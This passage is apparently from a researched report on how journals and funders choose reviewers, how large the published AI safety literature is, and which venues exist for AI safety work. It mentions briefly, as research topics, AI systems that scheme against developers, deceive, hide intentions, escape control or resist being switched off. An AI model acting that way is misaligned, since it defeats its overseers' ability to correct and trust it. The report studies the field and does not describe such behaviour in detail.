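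Many of these conferences now run their reviewing on OpenReview, which matches reviewers to submissions using the papers in each reviewer's profile. It has used language models such as SPECTER, which turns a paper's title and abstract into a list of numbers, so that papers on similar subjects get similar lists. SPECTER's developers used citations to train it, making a paper's list more like the lists of works it cites than those of other works. The citation network therefore influences the match even if the reviewer and the submission's authors have never cited each other.

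This process can fail a forum author in two ways. Organisers commonly recruit people who have already published at similar conferences, so she may never be invited. If she is, the software can use only the papers in her profile to match her with submissions. It may send her submissions on the topic of her old doctorate, although she has spent the past four years writing posts about deceptive language models. A preprint fixes much of the second problem, because she can add its title and abstract to her profile. This makes the problem fairly easy to fix in AI safety, but it takes longer in philosophy, where editors look for journal articles.

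### How funders choose reviewers

The US National Science Foundation (NSF), a large public funder of basic research, is unusually explicit about where it finds reviewers. NSF's *Merit Review Process* lists four sources: the programme officer's (the employee handling the proposal) own knowledge of the area, the references in the proposal, recent programmes of professional societies, and computer searches of journal articles. At least three outside reviewers usually read each proposal, according to NSF's *Merit Review*.

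This supports the commenter's account of how funders use references. Conferences and societies also have a use that the commenter didn't mention, since a talk at a society's meeting puts the speaker's name in a programme that NSF staff consult. A programme officer who reads the forum could still invite someone from it, but an applicant can't count on that.

NSF staff can also use a tool that searches proposals by keyword. According to NSF's *Find Reviewers*, it covers the full text of proposals submitted since November 2006 and the titles of older ones. It won't find researchers who have never been part of an NSF proposal. It includes unsuccessful proposals, so a failed application may still make a researcher easier to find.

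Some applications don't go to outside reviewers. In NSF training slides (2019), examples of proposals that only programme officers review include conferences costing under $50,000, rapid-response research and early-stage exploratory work. The organiser of a small workshop on existential risk would therefore have to convince only NSF staff, and NSF wouldn't need to find three specialists in a field that has very few. This may make the workshop easier to fund than the research its speakers want to do.

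The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the world's largest funder of biomedical research, relies on standing committees to review grant applications. According to the economist Danielle Li's draft paper *Expertise vs. Bias in Evaluation* (2013), there were about 180, each with a theme such as "Clinical Neuroplasticity and Neurotransmitters". A typical committee had 15 to 30 permanent members, who served for four years, and 10 to 20 temporary ones. It met three times a year and considered 40 to 80 applications each time.

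Applicants could request a committee and usually got their first choice, but for most of them only one or two committees were scientifically suitable. A new field may have no suitable committee, so its applications go to the closest match. Staff then assigned up to three committee members to assess each application. The committee rejected between a third and a half of applications without discussion, based on those members' initial scores.

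### A worked example with three reviewers

A short calculation shows why the choice of reviewers matters so much to a small field. Suppose a share p of eligible reviewers accept the field's premises, such as those of longtermism. An editor picks three reviewers at random, and the paper needs at least two who accept the premises. The probability that exactly two accept them is 3p²(1−p), since any of the three could be the one who doesn't, and the probability that all three do is p³. The chance of at least two is therefore 3p²(1−p) + p³.

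| Share who accept the premises (p) | At least one of three does | At least two do | All three do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 27% | 3% | 0.1% |
| 20% | 49% | 10% | 0.8% |
| 30% | 66% | 22% | 3% |
| 50% | 88% | 50% | 13% |

These values of p are only illustrations, but whenever p is small, the chance of a sympathetic majority is close to 3p². Doubling p from 10% to 20% therefore nearly quadruples that chance. A few more reviewers whom editors can find would make a large difference to a field that has hardly any.

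The model leaves out a lot. A philosopher may recommend a well-argued paper whose conclusion she rejects, and a reviewer who accepts the premises may still find the work sloppy. Editors also read the reports instead of counting votes. The last column of the table roughly describes an editor who rejects a paper after a single hostile report, and the "at least one" column roughly describes an editor who needs only one reviewer to champion it.

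Editors also don't pick reviewers at random. If the first person they ask declines and recommends a colleague, all three reviewers may come from the same circle. In the extreme case where the three always agree about the premises, the chance of a sympathetic majority is p, or 10% instead of 3% in the first row. This clustering helps a minority view, but the outcome then depends on which circle the editor happened to contact.

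Even reviewers from the same discipline disagree. Teplitskiy and colleagues cite an older review in which agreement between reviewers of NSF proposals ranged from 0.18 in chemical dynamics to 0.37 in economics, on a scale from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (perfect agreement). Some sociologists think this is partly a good thing. In *How Values and Uncertainty Shape Scientific Advance in Peer Review*, Smith, Kennard and colleagues (2025) conclude that uncertainty is built into peer review in science and engineering and is essential to its effectiveness and legitimacy. If so, an unpopular premise is only one of several reasons a paper might be rejected.

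### Reviewers who already cite the applicant

The forum commenter assumes that a field benefits when its own people review its work. Li tested a similar assumption with data on almost 100,000 NIH applications. She counted a reviewer as close to an applicant if the reviewer had cited the applicant's work in the previous five years.

Reviewers cite good scientists more often, so a simple comparison would confuse an applicant's closeness to reviewers with quality. To separate the two, Li compared applicants at the same meeting who had been cited by the same number of members, but by different numbers of permanent members. Permanent and temporary members had similar scientific qualifications, but permanent members had more influence. If the applicant cited by more permanent members did better, the likely cause was those members' influence.

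In the draft, each additional permanent committee member who had cited the applicant raised the chance of a grant by 3.1%. Teplitskiy and colleagues give the published estimate as 2.2%, a small effect that would raise a 20% chance to about 20.4%. But the method only measures the effect of giving more influence to a reviewer who has cited the applicant. It doesn't compare an applicant whom several members have cited with one whom nobody on the committee has ever read, which is the comparison a forum author would care about.

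Li also wanted to know whether close reviewers were helping their friends or recognising good work. In her model, a reviewer advises the committee but has a personal stake in applications from her own area. Let U be the value of the best alternative use of the money. The reviewer recommends an application outside her area if she expects its quality to exceed U. An application in her own area brings her an extra benefit B, perhaps because it draws attention to her subfield, so she recommends it if she expects its quality to exceed U − B. If U is 70 and B is 5, she will recommend an application in her area that she privately rates at 67, even though the committee would do better to spend the money on the alternative.

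But she can also judge work in her own area more accurately. She may recognise an application worth 85 that an outsider would score at 65, and reject one worth 50 that would have impressed him. Bias raises her scores for all applications in her area, while expertise raises them for good applications and lowers them for bad ones. Li used this difference to separate bias from expertise.

Li needed to know how good the rejected applications were. Applicants for large NIH grants often propose work that is nearly finished, and publish it whether or not they win. Li matched the titles of applications to later papers by the same scientist, kept only papers that appeared too early for the grant to have affected them, and used citations to those papers to measure the quality of the applications.

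*Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation* (2017) found that reviewers were both better informed and more biased about projects in their own area, and that the benefits of expertise "weakly" outweighed the harm from bias. Without reviewers from a project's own area, the average quality of funded projects would fall by around 3%, according to the American Economic Association's *How can we make sure the best medical science gets funded?* (2017). This advantage is modest, and measuring quality by citations, as this estimate does, would be awkward in a field whose readers mostly comment on a forum.

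For a new field, the trade-off is worse than the average suggests. If no reviewer knows the literature, the field's best applicants lose a judge who is both informed and friendly, and its weakest applicants may get away with mistakes that a specialist would catch. Yet recruiting the field's most committed supporters as reviewers wouldn't necessarily help. In Li's model, once a reviewer's bias (B) passes a certain level, the committee learns nothing from her advice about her own area, so it ignores the advice and never funds the application. Committees might soon start to ignore a panel member known to support every longtermist proposal.

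### Schools of thought

Most funders and journals deal with bias by excluding an applicant's closest associates, such as former supervisors and co-authors. Teplitskiy and colleagues doubt that this is enough. They obtained the reviews of 7,981 neuroscience manuscripts submitted to *PLOS ONE* in 2011 and 2012, and measured how closely each reviewer was connected to the authors by co-authorship. They counted a co-author as one step away, a co-author's co-author as two, and everyone else as three or more.

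Reviewers' scores rose by about 0.11 points with each step closer, on a scale from 1 (reject) to 4 (accept). A co-author would therefore give about 0.22 points more than a reviewer in the most distant group. This is surprising at *PLOS ONE*, which asks reviewers to judge only whether the science is valid and accepts about 70% of submissions, so the authors' friends have little reason to cheat. Reviewers two steps away had even less to gain, but they still gave higher scores than those further away.

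Teplitskiy and colleagues think the best explanation is that scientists who are close to each other in the network belong to the same "school of thought" and share views about which methods are sound. Neuroscientists disagree, for example, about how much experiments on mice reveal about humans. But the researchers had no independent measure of quality, so they can't tell whether close reviewers were too generous or distant ones too harsh. They recommend choosing reviewers from different parts of the network.

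This is probably the best evidence for the commenter's worry, because it concerns honest disagreement about premises and methods, which is what p stands for in the worked example. The effect was modest, though, and all the reviewers were judging neuroscience. A philosopher who thinks predictions about the next million years are worthless may disagree with a longtermist author more than any two neuroscientists disagree with each other.

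### When experts are harsher

An experiment at an American medical school gave the opposite result. For *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier* (2016), Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues helped run a real competition for research ideas on endocrine disease, with $2,500 prizes for the top 12. They recruited 142 faculty members, only some of whom worked on the disease, and randomly assigned each of them 15 of the 150 proposals to score. Evaluators didn't know who had written a proposal or who else was scoring it.

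Evaluators gave lower scores to proposals closer to their own expertise. On a scale from 1 to 10, the closest evaluators scored proposals around one point lower than the most distant ones. Because the assignment was random, Boudreau and colleagues can attribute this difference to the distance between the proposal and the evaluator's expertise. They think specialists notice more in a proposal, especially its problems, while anyone can see its merits. They also found signs that specialists ranked the best proposals more meaningfully than larger groups of less expert evaluators did.

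Boudreau and colleagues agree with Li that close reviewers know more. The studies differ on whether close reviewers are kinder, which may be because the reviewers worked under different conditions. NIH reviewers knew whose application they were reading and argued for it in front of colleagues, while the medical school's evaluators worked alone and didn't know whose proposal they were reading. The different measures of closeness may also matter. Li's close reviewers had cited the applicant, which usually means they found the work useful. Boudreau and colleagues compared subject keywords, and two people can share all their keywords but think each other's research is worthless.

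The experiment suggests that outsiders may judge work more generously than colleagues do, which is somewhat encouraging for forum authors. But everyone in the experiment presumably agreed that endocrine disease was worth treating. Longtermist applicants often need to persuade reviewers that their problem matters at all, and neither study tested that situation.

Boudreau and colleagues also studied novelty. They coded each proposal with standard medical keywords and measured its novelty as the fraction of keyword pairs that had never appeared together in PubMed, the main database of biomedical papers. A little novelty raised scores, but the most novel fifth of proposals scored markedly lower. The researchers couldn't assign novelty at random, so they controlled for many features of the proposals and their authors, using the 689 evaluations for which they had the data. They admit that highly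 novel ideas may still have been worse on average.

### Novel papers wait longer for citations

*Bias against novelty in science* (2017), by the economists Jian Wang, Reinhilde Veugelers and Paula Stephan, follows novel papers after their publication. It examines all the research articles in Web of Science from 2001 and counts a paper as novel if its reference list combines journals that no earlier paper had cited together, giving more weight to unlikely combinations. Much interdisciplinary work on existential risk could well count as novel by this measure.

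Highly novel papers were more likely than others to be among the top 1% most cited in the long run, but less likely to be among the most cited over short periods. They also tended to appear in journals with lower impact factors (a measure of how often other papers cite a journal's recent articles), and their extra citations came from other fields.

A funder who disliked novel proposals because they fail more often would miss some of the biggest successes. Novel papers also take longer to be cited, so an editor who uses citations to choose reviewers will be slow to discover researchers who write them, and the people who do cite those papers may work in departments where the editor never looks. This doesn't imply that an uncited forum post is important, because Wang and colleagues studied papers that had already passed peer review, and most papers with few early citations never get many later.

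### From reviews to grants and back again

A favourable review can help researchers win a grant. The grant pays for their time and for students, who produce papers that other authors cite. When a related proposal arrives, the programme officer sees the researchers' names in its references and asks them to review it. A field whose literature is mostly on forums may struggle to start this process.

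Recent work describes this cycle in science generally. *Scientific autonomy in the structural bubble* (2026) describes funding and publishing as successive filters, in which funders decide which projects researchers can carry out, and journals and reviewers decide which results enter the formal record. University evaluations then determine which of those results help a career. *Negotiating science funding*, a study of grants in Kazakhstan, adds that people learn to write proposals through experience, so earlier success makes later success easier. Sociologists call this the Matthew effect, after a line in the Gospel of Matthew about giving more to those who already have.

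The measured effects of closeness on a single decision are small, and they would have to accumulate over many decisions to hold back a whole field. The larger loss may come from people who never apply and so don't appear in data on applications. In Jessica Love's *When the Experts Are Biased*, Li asks whether a researcher who expected NIH to be biased against her field would put as much effort into her research or her application. Li told the American Economic Association that she also worries about students who look at a "clubby" field from outside and choose another one.

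Funders can also choose reviewers without looking at citations. In a trial by the Volkswagen Foundation, a private German funder, applicants in the same round reviewed each other's proposals. Tom Stafford, who helped to evaluate the trial, writes in *Distributed Peer Review* that computer science conferences already use a similar system for papers, but that nobody seems to have formally compared it with a funder's standard procedure before this trial. Under this system, even applicants with no publications become reviewers. But a lone longtermist in a general competition would still face reviewers from other fields, so who else applied would matter more to her than the method.

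The commenter's advice to publish in places that editors search is easier to follow, because no funder has to change its rules. But if authors in a small field mostly cite each other, an editor who looks for reviewers in their reference lists will find mostly insiders. Some supporters of effective altruism have wanted more control, and one proposal in *Creating more EA aligned journals or conferences* was to "start, influence or acquire" influential ones. A journal's owners could make p as high as they liked, but its reviews would then persuade fewer outsiders. Teplitskiy and colleagues describe a physics grants committee whose members noticed that every report on an application came from the same camp. One member said the reviewers "belonged to a mutual admiration society" and asked for more reports.

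## Where does AI safety research stand in the published literature?

Counts of published AI safety papers range from about 2,000 to more than 50,000, mostly because researchers searched different sources and defined AI safety differently. The field is growing fast by every count. But some topics that forum authors discuss a lot, such as AI systems that scheme against their developers, make up only a few percent of the safety papers at leading conferences.

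### Ways to count a field

The simplest way to find AI safety papers is a keyword search, but "alignment" can also mean lining up two medical images, and "bias" can be a statistical term. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, tested their keywords on papers they had labelled by hand. The safety keywords matched 91% of the safety papers, but also 41% of the others.

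A classifier is a program that sorts papers into categories, usually from the title and abstract. It may learn from examples that people have labelled, or it may be a language model following written instructions. Classifiers handle words with several meanings better, but somebody still has to write the definitions.

Citation maps group papers that cite each other heavily, so topics emerge without a list of keywords. The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a project of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, runs one called the Map of Science. ETO's *The state of global AI safety research* used it to identify notable clusters of safety work. Co-author networks link researchers who have written a paper together.

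### How the definition changes the count

ETO's *How we define AI safety tools* deliberately defines AI safety research broadly, as research on making AI systems do their intended job "with minimal adverse side effects" in real-world conditions. This covers robustness (whether a system still works when its inputs are noisy or hostile), explanations of a system's decisions, and unwanted bias. The definition still excludes much of what longtermists write about AI. It usually leaves out research agendas and theoretical arguments about ethics, and most policy research is unlikely to qualify. A paper on how AI might eventually destabilise governments wouldn't count either.

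In *Whose Safety?*, Silva and Oduro (2026) use a narrower definition based on the safety policies of leading AI companies. It covers work on highly capable systems that might pursue the wrong goals, escape control, or help someone cause a catastrophe. They classify work on bias as ethics and work on ordinary robustness as reliability.

Silva and Oduro also compared their labels with Roytburg and Miller's on the same papers. Of 1,882 papers that Roytburg and Miller had labelled as safety, Silva and Oduro's system labelled only 27% as safety, with 32% under general machine learning, 31% under reliability and 10% under ethics. The two teams used different language models, which may explain some of the disagreement. But they agreed on 81% of the papers that Roytburg and Miller had labelled as ethics, so the boundary of safety is much less settled than that of ethics.

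### The main counts

ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* estimated that about 45,000 AI safety articles appeared in English between 2018 and 2023. Annual output grew by 312% over that period, but safety was still about 2% of all AI research. The average safety article had 28 citations, compared with 16 for AI articles in general, which suggests that other researchers use the work. However, a few highly cited papers can raise an average, and the figure is weak evidence about alignment research in particular.

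ETO's newest data, on its page *AI safety*, cover 2019 to 2024. The page lists 11,829 articles with American authors, 21% of the total, which implies roughly 56,000 articles worldwide. American output grew by 66% over the period, Chinese output by 365% and Indian output by 1,481%. The American share was 30% in the previous data, but ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac* mentions improved records of where authors work, so the fall may not be real.

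In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) read a much smaller set of papers more closely. They searched Web of Science and Scopus in November 2023 for papers that combined AI terms with words beginning "safe", "robust" or "align". They added papers by following citations from 11 influential works, then screened the resulting 2,783 candidates and kept 383. Of their eight types of risk, the most common was noise and outliers in data, for example whether an image classifier still works when some of its training labels are wrong. The least common was undesirable behaviour, which includes work on whether an AI system would let people correct it or switch it off.

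Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh conclude that AI safety is a natural extension of older safety engineering, and that people can work on it without believing in existential risk. The papers they found support the second conclusion. The first depends more on their search terms, since a search for "robust" will return plenty of robustness research. They also excluded forums, which they acknowledge are central to some safety communities, and their search predates most of the recent growth.

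That growth is easiest to see at conferences. Silva and Oduro used language models to classify 69,290 papers from the main programmes of ten conferences. Safety papers rose from 34 in 2020 (0.5% of that year's papers) to 1,282 in 2025 (6.4%). Ethics stayed between 5% and 7%, and safety overtook it in 2025. *How much of ML research is about AI safety*, a 2026 forum post, found that safety's share at three machine learning conferences rose from 0.3% in 2019 to 8.3% in 2026, though the 2026 figure predates that year's NeurIPS. The post uses nearly the same categories as Silva and Oduro, so the two counts aren't fully independent.

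| Source | Papers searched | AI safety papers | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| ETO | English-language AI articles, 2018–2023 | About 45,000 | About 2% |
| Roytburg and Miller | 12 conferences, 2020–2025 | 2,874, plus 609 that mix safety and ethics | 2.8%, or 3.4% with the mixed papers |
| Silva and Oduro | 10 conferences, 2020–2025 | 2,182 | 3.1% |
| *How much of ML research is about AI safety* | 3 conferences, 2019–2026 | 2,328 | 4.2% |

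In Silva and Oduro's data, 72% of the conference papers were about interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) or training models to behave well. Only 28 of the 2,182 papers were mainly about scheming and deception, tests for dangerous capabilities, biological risks, or control, which means keeping a system safe even if it is trying to cause harm. In the forum count, 101 papers were on the same four topics, about 4% of the total. Researchers often publish such work as preprints, company reports or blog posts, which neither count includes. An editor who searches conference proceedings for an expert on AI control will therefore find very few names.

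### The divide between safety and ethics

In these studies, AI ethics mainly means research on harms to people and groups, such as discrimination and loss of privacy. Roytburg and Miller describe two arguments that keep the field separate from AI safety. Some ethics researchers think attention to speculative catastrophes takes money and talent away from people AI already harms. Some engineers reply that calls for justice or inclusivity are too vague to guide changes to a model.

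To measure the divide between safety and ethics research, Roytburg and Miller collected 102,329 conference papers and used keywords and then a language model to select 6,442 on either topic. They labelled each paper by the balance of safety and ethics keywords in it, and each author by the balance across their papers. Among the 4,564 authors with at least two papers, 83% of collaborations were between authors with the same label.

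The 83% figure probably overstates the divide. A shared paper counts towards the label of each co-author, so co-authors tend to get the same label whatever their wider interests. Roytburg and Miller tested their result by randomly shuffling the labels among authors, but this doesn't correct for the problem. They also don't explain how their calculation treated the 51% of authors who had a mix of safety and ethics keywords. In *Views on AI Aren't Binary*, Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas argue that a division into two camps describes the debate poorly.

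The study also measured the share of author pairs connected by a chain of at most five collaborations. For a safety author and an ethics author, the share was 16.9%, compared with 21.5% when the labels were shuffled, so there is some separation. But it was only 15.0% for two ethics authors, and 23.6% for two safety authors. Ethics researchers were connected to each other less often than to safety researchers, which looks more like one fairly connected group and one scattered group than two tight camps.

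### Who connects the two groups?

Roytburg and Miller don't name the people who connect safety and ethics, but they found that the 1% of authors with the most co-authors lay on 58% of the shortest paths between the two groups. They take this as a sign that contact depends on a small elite. But the figure was still 53% when the safety and ethics labels were shuffled. Well-connected people link almost any two groups in a network like this one, so most of the effect isn't specific to safety and ethics.

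*What holds AI safety together?*, by social science PhD students, maps the network of 1,815 people who wrote 200 well-known AI safety papers. Those who had worked at more than one institution were under 10% of the total, but over 60% of the top quarter when ranked by how often a person lies on the shortest path between two others. Most of them had moved between sectors in mid-career, often between universities and companies. The students chose the papers by hand, partly from forum reading lists. One commenter pointed out that a single training programme, MATS, had contributed to about 185 papers, so a larger collection might give different results.

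Safety and ethics researchers also both publish at the big technical conferences. Silva and Oduro found that 97% of safety papers and 66% of ethics papers appeared at machine learning and language-processing conferences. The three ethics conferences in their data, including FAccT, published only 63 safety papers in six years.

None of this shows who cites whom, because people can read and cite each other without collaborating. Roytburg and Miller measured co-authorship because citations are harder to interpret. In peer review, software that matches reviewers to similar papers will probably send safety papers mostly to safety researchers, while a safety author who submits to an ethics conference will probably get reviewers whose work is less similar to their own.

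Those reviewers may also expect different evidence. In Silva and Oduro's data, 94% of safety papers relied on automated measurements, compared with 69% of ethics papers. Only 1% of safety papers included a study of people, compared with 11% of ethics papers. About 11% of safety abstracts mentioned harm to people or social groups, compared with 78% of ethics abstracts, and no safety abstract named Black communities. Silva and Oduro argue that the field's definition of catastrophe leaves out harms that Black people already suffer. They admit that part of the result follows from their own definition, which counts most work on bias as ethics. But they also checked the wording of 254 abstracts about race, whatever their category, and found only three that described racial harm in the language of safety.

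### Do academics already do most of the work?

In 2017 the careers charity 80,000 Hours estimated that fewer than 100 people were working on how to make AI safe. Gavin Leech, then a PhD student, argued in *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large* (2020) that such figures missed a lot of useful work by academics with no connection to effective altruism. Leech estimated that 84,000 to 103,000 academic computer scientists worked on AI. If even a small fraction of their work helped with long-term AI safety, it could match everything the EA community did.

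Leech calculated the relevant share of academic AI research, SR, as follows:

SR = (C × CS × SL) + (S × SL)

Here C is the share of AI research that makes systems more capable, and CS is the part of it that also helps with short-term safety. S is the share directly about short-term safety, and SL is the part of short-term safety work that also helps with long-term safety.

If, for illustration, C is 80%, CS and S are 5% each, and SL is 10%, then SR is 0.9%, or 810 of 90,000 researchers. Leech assumed that this work was worth 80% less than deliberate work on advanced AI, which leaves the equivalent of 162 people. For comparison, Leech found 94 people who had posted on the Alignment Forum, a site for alignment research, since late 2018, and knew of 37 who worked on the subject full-time.

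The main objection is that the discount should be much bigger. One commenter thought that alignment probably needs focused attention, and that people working on something else won't help much with its core problems. A method that helps a classifier cope with blurry photographs may be useless against a system that hides its intentions, even if papers on both problems have "robust" in the title. The commenter guessed that the EA side had done about 70% of the work by value. A 95% discount would reduce the 162 people in the example to about 40. Nobody has measured the discount, and Leech had little confidence in the particular estimates.

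Another commenter doubted that the argument shows much about neglect, because animal welfare is still neglected even though thousands of academics study animals. Leech agreed that AI safety remained highly neglected relative to its importance, but wanted people to notice useful work outside their own circle.

Leech also predicted that ordinary academic incentives might lead to far more safety work than EA could produce. This seems to be happening, judging by the number of conference papers. According to *How much of ML research is about AI safety*, 5 of the 9 safety papers in 2019 had a link to a known safety organisation or funder, but only 150 of 954 did in 2026. The count misses an estimated 10% of such links and leaves out forum posts and reports, so it understates what the safety organisations produce. It also can't settle the argument about value, because it counts all safety papers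 equally, whether or not they help with the hardest problems.

The newcomers matter to the field's academic standing even if the critics are right about their research, because they can review papers and write reference letters, and many of them don't depend on the field's usual donors. The risk is that they will judge alignment papers by the standards of ordinary robustness research.

### Citations to forum posts

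Good figures on how often academic papers cite forum posts are hard to find. *Citability of LessWrong and the Alignment Forum*, a post on LessWrong, a forum where people discuss AI and reasoning, complained that neither site offered an easy way to cite its posts in academic papers. Preprints can do very well by comparison. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 preprint that set out a research agenda, has about 5,000 citing papers on Google Scholar, according to a commenter on *What holds AI safety together?*

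Even when academics cite a post, its author may get no credit. Roytburg and Miller's bibliography includes an Alignment Forum post about two kinds of misalignment and gives the author's name as "Alignment Forum".

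## Which conferences and societies does AI safety have?

Few of the safety papers at leading AI conferences deal with scheming or control, and much of the work on those topics has no peer-reviewed version. As of late 2026, authors who want peer review can submit to several venues. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a large learned society, runs a special track on alignment at its annual conference. The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI), founded in 2024, also holds a conference. Authors also go to workshops that publish no archival proceedings, mainly for comments and contacts.

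| | AAAI alignment track | IASEAI conference | Non-archival workshops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entry on a CV | Archival paper at an established conference | Archival paper at a new conference, or a non-archival one | A talk or poster |
| Length | 7 pages plus references | 10 pages plus references | Varies |
| Selection | AAAI's reviewers, using alignment criteria | Double-blind review | Light review or an invitation |
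| Suits | Technical papers with a solid evaluation | Work that crosses into law, policy or ethics | Unfinished work, and people looking for collaborators |

### The alignment track at AAAI

The alignment track ran at AAAI-25 in Philadelphia and AAAI-26 in Singapore, and will run at AAAI-27 in Montréal in February 2027. In the call for AAAI-26, AAAI (2025) said it wanted researchers to treat alignment problems as fundamental questions, on a level with research on making AI more capable. AAAI (2026) repeated this aim in the AAAI-27 call.

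The track has its own chairs and its own review criteria. For AAAI-26, reviewers had to consider four questions:

- Does the paper address a problem central to building safe and secure AI that is aligned with human values?
- Does it place itself within the alignment literature?
- Does it offer a new method, perspective or analysis?
- Is the evaluation good enough to show that the work is useful for alignment?

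AAAI-27 adds a fifth criterion, which gives credit for a rigorous measurement, dataset, benchmark or tool that other researchers can build on.

The question about relevance probably helps alignment authors most. Main-track reviewers score the significance of the problem, so a reviewer who thinks AI systems will never resist their developers can mark a paper down for studying the possibility. Under the alignment criteria the problem counts, so even a reviewer who doesn't believe in it has one less respectable reason to reject the paper.

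The question about literature takes longer to have an effect. Authors who ignore earlier alignment research may lose marks, so they have a reason to cite it, and those citations make alignment researchers easier for editors and funders to find. Forum posts benefit less, because AAAI expects authors to cite the most relevant refereed publications but excuses them for not knowing all the unrefereed work, according to its general instructions for AAAI-27. Reviewers may still consider an unrefereed text if it is widely known in the field.

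AAAI also expanded the list of keywords that alignment authors can attach to their papers, from 12 for AAAI-26 to 22 for AAAI-27. The new ones include "AI Control and Monitoring" and "Manipulation and Sycophancy", while "Recursive Self-Improvement" has replaced "Superintelligence". An agreed label makes it easier to find the few people who work on a topic such as AI control.

Authors have to choose one track, because AAAI won't transfer papers between them. For AAAI-27, full papers for the alignment track were due on 21 August, more than three weeks after the main track's deadline. The main track announced its early rejections on 24 September, too late for rejected authors to submit to the alignment track. The alignment track's timetable lists no early rejections, although the previous year's did, so all authors in that track may get a chance to respond to reviewers.

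Independent researchers who create an OpenReview profile without an institutional email address may wait up to two weeks for moderators to approve it.

### What the track has published

The alignment volume of AAAI's proceedings grew from 586 pages at AAAI-25 (AAAI, 2025) to nearly 1,000 pages at AAAI-26, with 106 papers (AAAI, 2026). If papers were about as long in both years, the AAAI-25 volume has a little over 60 papers, and the number of papers grew by about two-thirds. Alignment may only have grown as fast as the conference, since the full proceedings went from 28 issues to 48, according to AAAI.

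Many of the 106 papers are on topics that forum authors would recognise. *LieCraft* tests how well language models deceive, *FindTheFlaws* provides material for research on supervising very capable systems, and another paper examines whether regulators could detect developers who split up their computing to avoid rules. The philosopher Seth Lazar co-wrote *Beyond Verdicts*, on the moral competence of language models, so a philosopher can earn credit here for work that might have been too technical for a philosophy journal.

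Other papers cover melanoma diagnosis, essay writing in Chinese and the colour perception of vision models. One presents a "Shape-Realism Alignment Metric" for three-dimensional shapes, which seems to use "alignment" in a different sense from most of the other papers. This breadth makes it easier for newcomers to get in, but a paper on deception may get a reviewer who joined the track through medical imaging.

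A hiring committee will see an AAAI paper on the CV whether it came from the alignment track or the main one. It is harder to judge whether the track has given alignment the same standing as capabilities research. Many machine learning researchers rate NeurIPS and ICML above AAAI, and some of them might see a separate track with its own criteria as an easier way in. Acceptance rates for the two tracks would help settle this, but the proceedings don't include them.

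### The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI

IASEAI grew out of the AI Safety Summit that the British government held at Bletchley Park in November 2023. According to CDAC Network, a humanitarian organisation affiliated with IASEAI, the steering committee formed in May 2024 and the non-profit became a legal entity that November. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of the best-known AI textbook, chaired the committee and became the association's president.

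The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI) held its first conference on 6 and 7 February 2025 at the OECD's headquarters in Paris. Attendance was free but by invitation, and people had to send a statement of interest or an abstract to be invited, according to Civic Tech Field Guide's *Conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI)*. The second conference ran from 24 to 26 February 2026 at UNESCO House, also in Paris.

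Attendance figures are hard to compare. CDAC Network wrote that the 2025 meeting drew thousands of participants, while Forbes' *As Davos & India Celebrated AI, Paris Sounded The Alarm* counted more than 800 researchers from 65 countries at the 2026 meeting. The conference probably didn't shrink that much. The first figure may include online viewers, and the second covers only researchers who came to UNESCO House.

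The editors' preface to AAAI's *Proceedings of the 2nd IASEAI Conference (IASEAI'26)* (2026) describes the volume as the association's first peer-reviewed proceedings. Reviewers and authors did not know each other's names, and authors could respond to their reviews before the final decisions. The organisers accepted 92 of the 300 research papers submitted (31%). That looks less selective than the leading computing conferences, although the rate also depends on the quality of the submissions.

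Only 57 of the 92 accepted papers appear in full. The other 35 are non-archival, so the organisers published just their titles and abstracts, and the authors can still send the full text to a journal. FAccT's organisers offered a similar choice. More than a third of the papers were non-archival, which suggests that many authors valued the audience at IASEAI but expected more credit elsewhere.

AAAI Press published the volume of archival papers on 15 July 2026. AAAI registers a DOI (a permanent identifier) for each paper and checks the title, authors and other details that search engines use to index it. Forum posts usually don't get a DOI or these checks. IASEAI also allows ten pages, compared with AAAI's seven, which leaves more space for an argument.

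The proceedings include work that reviewers at a machine learning conference might not know how to review. The papers AAAI lists include a proposed international agreement to prevent the premature creation of superintelligence, an article on legal protection under the EU's AI Act, and a comparison of AI companies' environmental policies with their actual impact. Another paper tests whether leading models are capable of stealth and aware of their situation, abilities that a scheming system would need. The proceedings also include Roytburg and Miller's study of the gap between safety and ethics research.

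One of the association's purposes is to close that gap. The organisers of the 2026 conference grouped talks around questions, such as what part AI should play in human conflict, instead of labelling sessions "alignment" or "fairness". This puts safety and ethics researchers in the same sessions. It will take a few years to see whether they start to write papers together.

The volume also shows how small the community is. Jaime Fernández Fisac, one of its three editors, co-wrote two of the papers. Editors of conference proceedings often publish in them, and the reviewing was double-blind, but a larger field could more easily keep editors and authors separate.

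### Who runs and pays for IASEAI?

IASEAI has more than 2,000 members, according to CDAC Network. Organisations can join as affiliates, as Oxford University's Institute for Ethics in AI has done. A Council develops the association's policies and advises on research, policy, education and community building. Its community committee includes Margaret Mitchell of the AI company Hugging Face and Francesca Rossi of IBM. Members of established learned societies usually elect their officers, but IASEAI seems to have appointed at least some of its first Council, including CDAC Network's director, Helen McElhinney.

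IASEAI also campaigns for enforceable rules for AI companies, and it ended its first conference with a ten-point call to action for lawmakers and others. Most learned societies occasionally lobby governments, often for research funding. But when a society calls for regulation and also reviews papers on whether regulation is needed, sceptics can easily accuse it of bias, even if its reviewers are fair.

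IASEAI's funding could attract the same kind of criticism that Templeton's money did in evolutionary biology. In February 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on catastrophic risks from AI, published its recommendation of a $1.85 million grant to IASEAI for general support (Future of Life Institute, *International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI)*, 2025). A second grant, of $1.95 million, followed in July 2026 (Future of Life Institute, *International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI)*, 2026). IASEAI's Council and affiliates include people from companies, universities and humanitarian groups who don't share the Institute's priorities, which gives it some protection from such criticism, but income from conference fees and membership dues would protect it better.

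### Workshops and small meetings

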